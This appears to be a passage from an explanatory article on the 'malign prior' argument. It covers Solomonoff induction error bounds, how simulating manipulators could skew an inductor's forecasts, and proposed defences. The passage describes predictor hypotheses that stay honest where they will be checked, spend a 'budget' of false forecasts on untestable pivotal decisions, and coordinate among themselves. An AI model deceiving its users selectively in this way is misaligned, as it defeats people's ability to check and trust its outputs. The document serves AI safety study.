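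$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big[1-P(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\big]\ \le\ \ln\frac1w$$

The probability the inductor gives to the true sequence so far starts at 1 and falls each time the inductor puts probability on something that doesn't happen. It can never fall below w, because the correct program alone contributes that much, so the total probability the inductor puts on wrong predictions is limited. A similar bound holds on average in worlds that involve chance.

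For an intended model of 1,000 bits, the errors can add up to at most 693 over all time. The real limit could be much larger, because Xu guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, and a model of that length would allow a total error of about 5.5 million. The total is still finite, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero.

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, John Wentworth counters the argument for manipulation with this guarantee that, given enough data, the inductor predicts as well as the best computable predictor in any computable world. Manipulators who keep making false forecasts lose all their weight, so they have no lasting influence. The users only have to give the inductor enough data before asking it anything, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

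Wentworth also points out that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world that responds to the forecasts of an uncomputable inductor isn't computable. Someone could run a copy of the inductor, see what it expects and arrange the opposite. Wentworth concludes that manipulation depends on this kind of feedback between forecasts and the world, and expects the problem to disappear once we have a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

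Christiano replied that manipulation requires only that some important decisions provide no feedback and that the manipulators can recognize those decisions. They can then be honest everywhere else. He doesn't see why a better theory of embedded predictors would help, since replacing the universal prior with a reflective oracle seems to leave the problem unchanged. He agrees that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

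Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought that catastrophes were irrelevant. He thought the main issue was whether users could tell which answers are right for every type of question that manipulators could recognize, because users could then include such questions in the data. Christiano answered that users would also have to find those questions in advance, or the first one they encountered could be fatal.

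Christiano's reply is stronger for a single irreversible decision, because the guarantee limits the sum of the errors but barely constrains when they happen. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the universal prior is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at a particular time. Wentworth is still right that manipulators can't keep making forecasts that the data refute.

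The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter preferred a computable inductor with limits on the length and running time of its programs, and thought that its error bound would keep out programs with goals. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* gives a bound of this type. The total expected error, in bits, is at most the complexity of the program behind the data plus the randomness that no predictor could remove, even if the later data look very different from the earlier data. Another commenter replied that a program with goals can also have an excellent average record and can choose when to be wrong, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds could rule such programs out.

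Chernov and colleagues do prove a bound on future errors that takes account of what the inductor has already seen. Up to a constant, the remaining error in bits is at most

$$K(\mu\mid x)+K(t)$$

Here K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct model μ from the past data x, and K(t) is the length of the shortest description of the current time. In the paper's example, a camera shows the same complicated 512-by-512-pixel picture forever. The older bound allows about 6.3 million errors, because the picture takes that many bits to describe. The new bound allows only a small constant number of errors after the first picture.

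The proof relies on a predictor that copies the universal prior's forecasts up to time t and then switches to a model it reconstructs from the data. This predictor has some weight of its own, without any civilization needing to be involved, so it limits how far ahead the manipulators can be when they all make a false forecast. But the limit may be too high to protect anyone, because the constant includes the bits needed to describe the universal prior within itself, and Christiano expects that description to take many bits.

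The term K(t) also bears on Wyeth's argument that opportunities for manipulation become rarer. Wyeth expects pivotal moments to have short descriptions, which few moments can have. Fewer than 2²⁰ (about a million) can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is at most about one in a thousand of the first billion observations. The inductor should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes. But description lengths grow very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that the possibility of intervention could affect forecasts for many years, especially around important moments.

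### A budget for false forecasts

Hutter's argument also works from the present onward if we replace the intended model's prior weight with its current share of the posterior, which is 1/1,001 in the example. If the intended model predicts the rest of the data with certainty, the inductor's future errors can add up to at most ln 1,001, or about 6.9. Measured as log loss in bits, the limit is log₂ 1,001, or just under 10. Each time the inductor gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, its log loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most nine more times.

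The manipulators' advantage in bits thus limits how much false forecasting they can do before they lose their lead over the intended model. How quickly they lose it depends on how extreme the forecasts are. If a plan really has a 0.9 chance of success and the users try it, a manipulator that forecasts p loses log₂(0.9/p) bits relative to the intended model when the plan succeeds, and gains log₂((1 − p)/0.1) bits when it fails.

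| Manipulators' forecast | Bits lost if the plan succeeds | Average bits lost | Tests that use up 10 bits on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6.49 | 5.51 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9.81 | 8.50 | 1 |

Manipulators can keep telling mild falsehoods for much longer. If the users go ahead only with plans that have at least a 60% chance of success, the manipulators can stop this one by forecasting 0.5 and keep most of their budget. A forecast of exactly zero would use up the whole budget if the plan then succeeded. The budget could also be much larger. Christiano mentions a case in which manipulators have more than 99.9999999% of the posterior, a lead of about 30 bits. That would be enough for about 56 tested forecasts of 0.5, or three or four of 0.001.

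An agreement also has to settle how the members divide any loss of weight. They could all forecast a 0.5 chance that the plan succeeds and share the loss equally. Or members with about 44% of the group's weight could forecast certain failure while the others forecast a 0.9 chance of success, which also brings the group's forecast down to 0.5. If the plan succeeded, the group would lose 0.85 bits either way, but under the second arrangement the members who forecast certain failure would lose all their weight.

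All these figures assume that someone tests the forecast. If the users abandon the plan, they never find out whether it would have worked, and the manipulators lose nothing. As a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out, manipulators can make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. Manipulators can therefore discourage a good plan more easily than they can encourage a bad one, which the users would try and see fail. This difference disappears if the failure leaves nobody able to use the inductor again.

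Some harmful forecasts are true. Suppose a bank will survive if the inductor predicts that it will, but will collapse if the inductor predicts a collapse, because its customers will rush to withdraw their money. Manipulators can predict the collapse and be right, so they lose no weight. The guarantee doesn't apply because the outcome depends on the inductor's prediction.

Wei Dai suggests that simulators could also avoid losing weight over time. After each intervention, they could stop that simulation and use the computing power to start a new one that matches the inductor's real history so far, so they would always have simulations that haven't yet diverged from it. This can't restore the weight they have already lost, however, because the prior fixes the weight of every program at the start, including those that read the later simulations.

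### A share for the inductor's own civilization

An agreement might include the users' own civilization and give its goals some weight in the compromise values. The forecasts would then partly serve the users, but this need not make them more honest on average. The manipulators must still either encourage a plan or discourage it. If the users' goals have a weight of λ, the others' goals have a weight of 1 − λ, and the plan is worth u to the users but would cost the others v, the agreement favors the plan when

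$$\lambda u>(1-\lambda)v$$

If λ is one half, the users get their way whenever they care about the plan more than the others do. If λ is 0.1%, the intended model's share in the example, they must care more than 999 times as much. They would still do well on questions that nobody else cared about, but the manipulators had little reason to deceive them about those anyway.

A small share is more useful when the answer isn't just yes or no. Xu's example is asking what program to write and run next, which would let manipulators write themselves into the users' universe. Xu's last-resort case, using the prior to choose humanity's utility function, is even more open-ended. A utility function can divide resources among many goals, so a coalition could leave humanity a small part of the future instead of a small chance of getting what it wants.

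Suppose human values get 0.1% of all resources. If value is proportional to resources, that is worth 0.1% of a future humanity controls completely. If value grows with the square root of resources, it is worth about 3.2%. Humanity should take the gamble only if its chance of a good future by any other route is below 0.1% in the first case or 3.2% in the second, counting every other outcome as worthless.

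The result also depends on how humanity turns the posterior into one utility function. If it adopts the most probable function, the strongest of several rivals can gain all the influence. If it averages the functions by weight, the rivals get a compromise without negotiating, but each can increase its influence by multiplying its own function by a huge number. Humanity would have to rescale the functions before averaging them, which raises the same problem as choosing weights in ECL.

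The intended model gives less protection here than it does for the plan. It predicts data, and no amount of data about the world settles which utility function humanity ought to adopt, so even complete non-interference might fail to produce human values. The answer also can't be tested later, because the chosen function controls everything that follows. The manipulators can put all their resources into this one answer, and humanity's share depends entirely on whether they agreed to leave it one and keep to the agreement.

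## What the inductor's users can do in reply

Manipulators gain only if the users act on the inductor's forecasts. The users can therefore defend themselves by changing which inductor they use, what they ask it and when they act on its forecasts. A good defence would make manipulation unrewarding without preventing fair trades.

### Refusing to ask

The users' simplest defence is to avoid using the prior for pivotal decisions. A civilization that expects this has no reason to target them, and if most civilizations reason the same way, few will manipulate the prior. Trade is still possible, because the users keep their resources and can judge a partner by other means.

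Users who abandon the universal prior still need some way to predict, and its replacement may have the same weakness. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a predictor is vulnerable if it favors simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can work out which civilizations would want to simulate it. Any powerful predictor has to favor simple explanations. It is dangerous to rely on the predictor being too weak to reason about simulators, since it may improve. Kosoy concludes that a robust defence probably has to change how the predictor states its hypotheses.

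One possible replacement is the speed prior, which penalizes a program for both its length and the logarithm of its running time. If each doubling of the running time adds a one-bit penalty, a program that takes 2²⁰⁰ steps to evolve a civilization is penalized 200 bits. But Xu cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign too. Searching for a neural network that makes good predictions may be quicker than searching for one that also runs efficiently, so the fastest overall method may produce a network with spare running time that it could use for manipulation.

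*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an early forum post, adds that a program could reason abstractly about the chance that aliens control what the inductor sees, without simulating the aliens' universe. Such a program might be both short and fast. A commenter asked how it would know what the aliens would write without simulating them. The speed prior therefore looks like a good defence against programs that simulate whole universes, but it may not stop programs that only reason about them.

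### Choosing an unpredictable machine

Users who want to keep the universal prior could make it harder to manipulate. Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine which universal Turing machine they use. A civilization would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out which machine they had chosen. Without knowing that, it couldn't concentrate on the inductors whose machines favor it.

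Xu estimates that a manipulator gains 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on inductors with suitable machines and another 10 by ignoring unimportant decisions. An unpredictable machine removes only the first advantage. The remaining 10 bits would still favor the manipulator over the intended model by about 1,000 to 1 if the two were otherwise equal.

The users would also have to keep the historical details out of the inductor's data, because otherwise a manipulator could ignore every data stream whose details pointed to an unfavorable machine.

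Xu notes that the defence assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. It also assumes that manipulators can't coordinate. Suppose the users choose among 1,000 machines, and a different civilization dominates on each. The civilizations could agree that whichever one the users' choice favors will push for a compromise between all their values. The users would then get the same false forecast from every machine.

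The users also cannot safely choose from all possible machines. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) describes a convoluted machine on which "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program. Such a machine could mislead users who had to decide before collecting much data. But if they choose only among reasonable machines, a very simple universe may have a short program on all of them. Choosing a machine unpredictably is therefore most useful against manipulators who depend on the peculiarities of one machine.

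Randomizing the decision itself doesn't help. A commenter on *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* suggested deciding by which side of one's face a falling leaf hits, so that simulators would have to model the weather. Matolcsi replied that the simulators could use a random number generator instead and lose no information. Choosing the universal machine at random is different because it changes which programs are short. It doesn't prevent trade, though, since a partner can predict what the users would do in return without knowing their machine.

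### Using inductors often

Another commenter on the same post argues that manipulation has much less effect if the users can copy their inductor freely. The intended model has to specify where in its universe the data come from. A manipulator that has identified this universe has also identified the inductor if there is only one, but if there are many, the manipulator also has to specify which one. As the number of uses grows without limit, the manipulator loses its advantage from knowing that its target is an inductor.

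For example, suppose the intended model needs 100 bits to locate the inductor's data, and the manipulator needs k bits to pick out one of 2ᵏ equally important uses. The manipulator saves 100 bits if there is one use, but only 40 if there are 2⁶⁰.

However, manipulators don't treat all uses alike. Suppose the users ask one pivotal question and a million routine ones, each a billionth as important. The routine questions add only 0.1% to the total importance, so a manipulator that divides its weight among questions in proportion to their importance loses about 0.0014 bits on the pivotal one. If the million other questions were equally important, it would lose about 20 bits. Users therefore can't protect a pivotal decision by surrounding it with trivial ones, and a civilization's first important use of an inductor is particularly exposed. Users would do better to split the decision into many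 smaller ones of similar importance, which would also give them more chances to catch false forecasts. Frequent use only reduces the reward for manipulation, and it leaves trade possible.

### Weighing outcomes by importance

The users could also change what they ask. Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake in the Oracle story was asking for the probability that the President would approve. Simulators can raise that probability by running many short simulations in which very little is at stake, whereas the real decision determines who controls large parts of a universe.

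A person can believe that they are probably in a simulation and still act almost entirely as if they aren't. While writing the post, for example, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance of being in a short simulation that would end soon afterwards, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. Matolcsi still wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because the money would be worthless if the simulation were about to end and could do a lot of good if the world is real.

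In the 2026 post, Matolcsi goes further and argues that questions about simulations have no useful answer in terms of probability. The post's example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. If she bets money every time she wakes, she breaks even by treating heads as having a probability of 1/3. If the prize is chocolate, and she thinks that eating it twice and forgetting both times is no better than eating it once, the figure is about 0.38. Because the "probability" depends on what she values, Matolcsi prefers to ask which action would lead to a better world.

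The users of an inductor could do something similar by weighting each program's forecast by how much depends on the decision in the world it describes. If program i has weight wᵢ, importance vᵢ and forecast Pᵢ, the weighted forecast is

$$F=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i P_i}{\sum_i w_i v_i}$$

Suppose the intended model gives a plan a 0.9 chance of success, and the manipulators all say the plan will fail. The table shows the weighted forecast for two sizes of the manipulators' lead.

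| Importance of the real decision relative to the simulated one | Forecast if manipulators lead by 1,000 to 1 | Forecast if they lead by 2³⁰ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | Less than 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | Less than 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 0.899 | 0.0008 |
| 1 billion | 0.900 | 0.43 |
| 1 trillion | 0.900 | 0.899 |

The defence works if the real decision's importance relative to the simulated one is much greater than the manipulators' lead. Simulators could overcome it only by making the simulated decision matter more. Matolcsi regards this as a fair deal that ought to influence the users. Weighting decisions correctly by importance therefore removes the reward for manipulation that uses few resources, while leaving trade possible.

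But the users have to know what is important. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes aliens who build real planets resembling Earth instead of simulating it. On each "zoo" planet, people ask an inductor to predict what someone in a sealed room will write, and nanobots make that person write what the aliens want. Most inductors in Earth's situation would then be on zoo planets. Weighting inductors by their influence over the universe seems to solve the problem, since a natural Earth has a much larger future than a zoo planet.

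The aliens could respond by giving the zoo planets control of a region that the users' measure overvalues. If each of 1,000 zoo planets got a worthless region that the measure counts as equal to everything a natural Earth could influence, the measure would favor the aliens' forecast by 1,000 to 1. The post compares this to a careless acausal trade, in which someone agrees to a deal before knowing which resources they value. It expresses pessimism about finding the right measure before one can do induction, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

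A commenter replied that the users don't need a separate measure of importance if the agent making the decision already has the right goals. In a discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano similarly suggested that an agent should choose actions by their expected value and use induction only to learn how its choices affect what it cares about. Manipulators might then dominate the agent's forecast of its experiences without dominating its decisions.

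The difficulty returns if the agent learns its goals by observing people, because manipulators can corrupt its predictions about them. The commenter proposed that the agent learn only what people want over periods for which all the leading hypotheses agree. This would probably teach it only intermediate goals, such as keeping people safe and in control. Importance weighting is therefore much more useful to people who already know roughly what they want than to an agent that must learn its goals through the same inductor.

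### Refusing to yield

Users can also adopt a policy of not yielding to manipulation. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes refusing to do what manipulators want if they manipulate only because they expect it to work. A manipulator that can predict this refusal has no reason to manipulate the users.

The commenter argues that such a policy also changes what the users should believe. A manipulator imitates their world only if it expects to influence them. If their policy gives the manipulator no influence, it doesn't create the imitation, so the users can conclude that they aren't in one.

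Another participant objected that the users need a prior to reason about their situation, and manipulators may already dominate it. A manipulated belief looks like any other, so an agent's model of the world might suddenly predict disaster after almost every available action, with no sign of tampering. The agent can't ignore its beliefs when it chooses, and the suspicion that they are manipulated is itself a belief. The two participants didn't resolve this, partly because nobody has a formal theory of what would be true if an agent reasoned differently.

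To apply the policy to a forecast, the users must predict what the inductor would have told them if the manipulators had expected them to ignore it. If the forecast would have been the same, they can follow it. If the inductor gave 0.0009 but would have given 0.9, they should ignore it. But users who could work this out would hardly need the inductor. The users could instead ignore every forecast about a certain kind of decision, but that amounts to refusing to use the prior. The manipulators must also be able to predict the users' policy, or they may manipulate the forecast anyway.

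The policy could also rule out good trades, because people make fair offers only when they expect someone to accept. The users should therefore refuse only when being known to yield would leave them worse off than being known to refuse. For example, the Oracle's users would do better if they were known to ignore such forecasts, while an AI that can get ten planets for sparing humanity would do worse if it were known to refuse such offers. This test allows trade, but it requires the users to understand the other side's motives well.

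### Removing the observer's special place

Kosoy's approach changes the form of the inductor's hypotheses. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she discusses bridge rules, which translate the particles and fields of physics into a camera's pixels. These rules serve as the intended model's output channel. Kosoy suggests that manipulators might save 100 bits by using a simpler rule, which would multiply their relative weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

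She illustrates the underlying problem with the example of a towel thrown over the camera. If hypotheses are about pixels, "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black" takes only a few more bits to specify than "the laws of physics never change". A physicist would find the first hypothesis absurd, because nothing in physics makes one camera special.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that describe the world from the outside. The agent knows its source code and looks for places in each possible world where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there, so it doesn't need a separate bridge rule. The approach is "infra-Bayesian" because, when the world is too complex to model exactly, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case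 expected result across the set.

Kosoy accepts that some malign hypotheses would remain, but thinks they would lose their enormous advantage. The users could then use a confidence threshold, acting only if all hypotheses above a certain share of the posterior agree. If the malign hypotheses had 1,000 times the intended model's share, a threshold of 0.05% would still let the intended model's disagreement stop the users from acting. A much larger advantage would require a much lower threshold, and disagreement from hypotheses that were merely bad would then keep stopping the users.

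In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano doubts that removing bridge rules is enough. He thinks thresholds work only if the intended model is within about 30 bits of the manipulators. The manipulators would still benefit from concentrating on influential decisions. Xu estimates that benefit at 30 to 40 bits, which could use up the whole margin. An unpredictable machine might reduce the benefit to about 10 bits, so the two defences could work much better together than separately.

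Christiano thinks ruling out malign hypotheses requires evaluating actions by their consequences, which would also deal with the bridge rule problem. Kosoy answered that physicalism more or less does this, since it evaluates whole policies updatelessly. Christiano agreed that any such approach seemed fine, but wasn't sure how a physicalist agent differed from other agents that don't use the universal prior directly.

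Kosoy also suspects, but hasn't proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree about it, because none of them would privilege its own viewpoint. The Oracle and the farmer would then no longer disagree about whether they were in a simulation. The approach doesn't rule out bargaining with simulators, since she thinks physicalism would help to explain acausal bargains between universes. Physicalism is the most direct response to the manipulators' advantage in locating an inductor, but it can't be a complete defence while they still gain an advantage by choosing important decisions.

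### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth came to a similar diagnosis in 2025 after conversations with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and, especially, Sam Eisenstat. On this account, the universal prior assigns too little probability to receiving data from a robot's sensors, because it gives little weight to the possibility that it is running on a computer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies how AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with the universal prior, fails when it is part of the world it predicts.

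Wyeth compares the case for manipulation to an argument for God. It would be surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator made the universe and cares about beings like itself. In that case, one had better do what the creator wants. Wyeth used to believe that the universal prior would give this reasoning little weight, because a creator makes the explanation more complicated, but now thinks the prior gives it more weight than people should, because it treats the fact that it is a thinker as an unexplained coincidence.

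Wyeth accepted this flaw but still wasn't convinced that manipulation would succeed. For it to work, the manipulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and give that life plenty of computing power, and the users' universe should at least be computable. Even if all this is true, Wyeth doesn't expect the manipulators to start far ahead of their competitors. Wyeth is also unsure whether the question matters in practice for AI alignment.

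A commenter who had argued that any badly mistaken prior could be exploited later agreed with Wyeth about what would happen in practice. The commenter expects early superintelligent AIs to reason with common-sense heuristics instead of a fixed prior, and to study problems like this one before adopting a formal method. Such AIs would be harder to trick, provided they can revise their methods without relying on the forecasts they distrust.

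Wyeth's post drew a long discussion but few follow-up posts. In February 2026, it was still the newest post listed on LessWrong's page *Malign Prior Arguments*. Matolcsi took up the issue again that May and was less reassuring about the mathematics. Matolcsi thinks that every formal prior proposed so far that comes to mind is vulnerable to simulators, so replacing the universal prior with another formula wouldn't be enough. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday questions, assuming that the world isn't a simulation.
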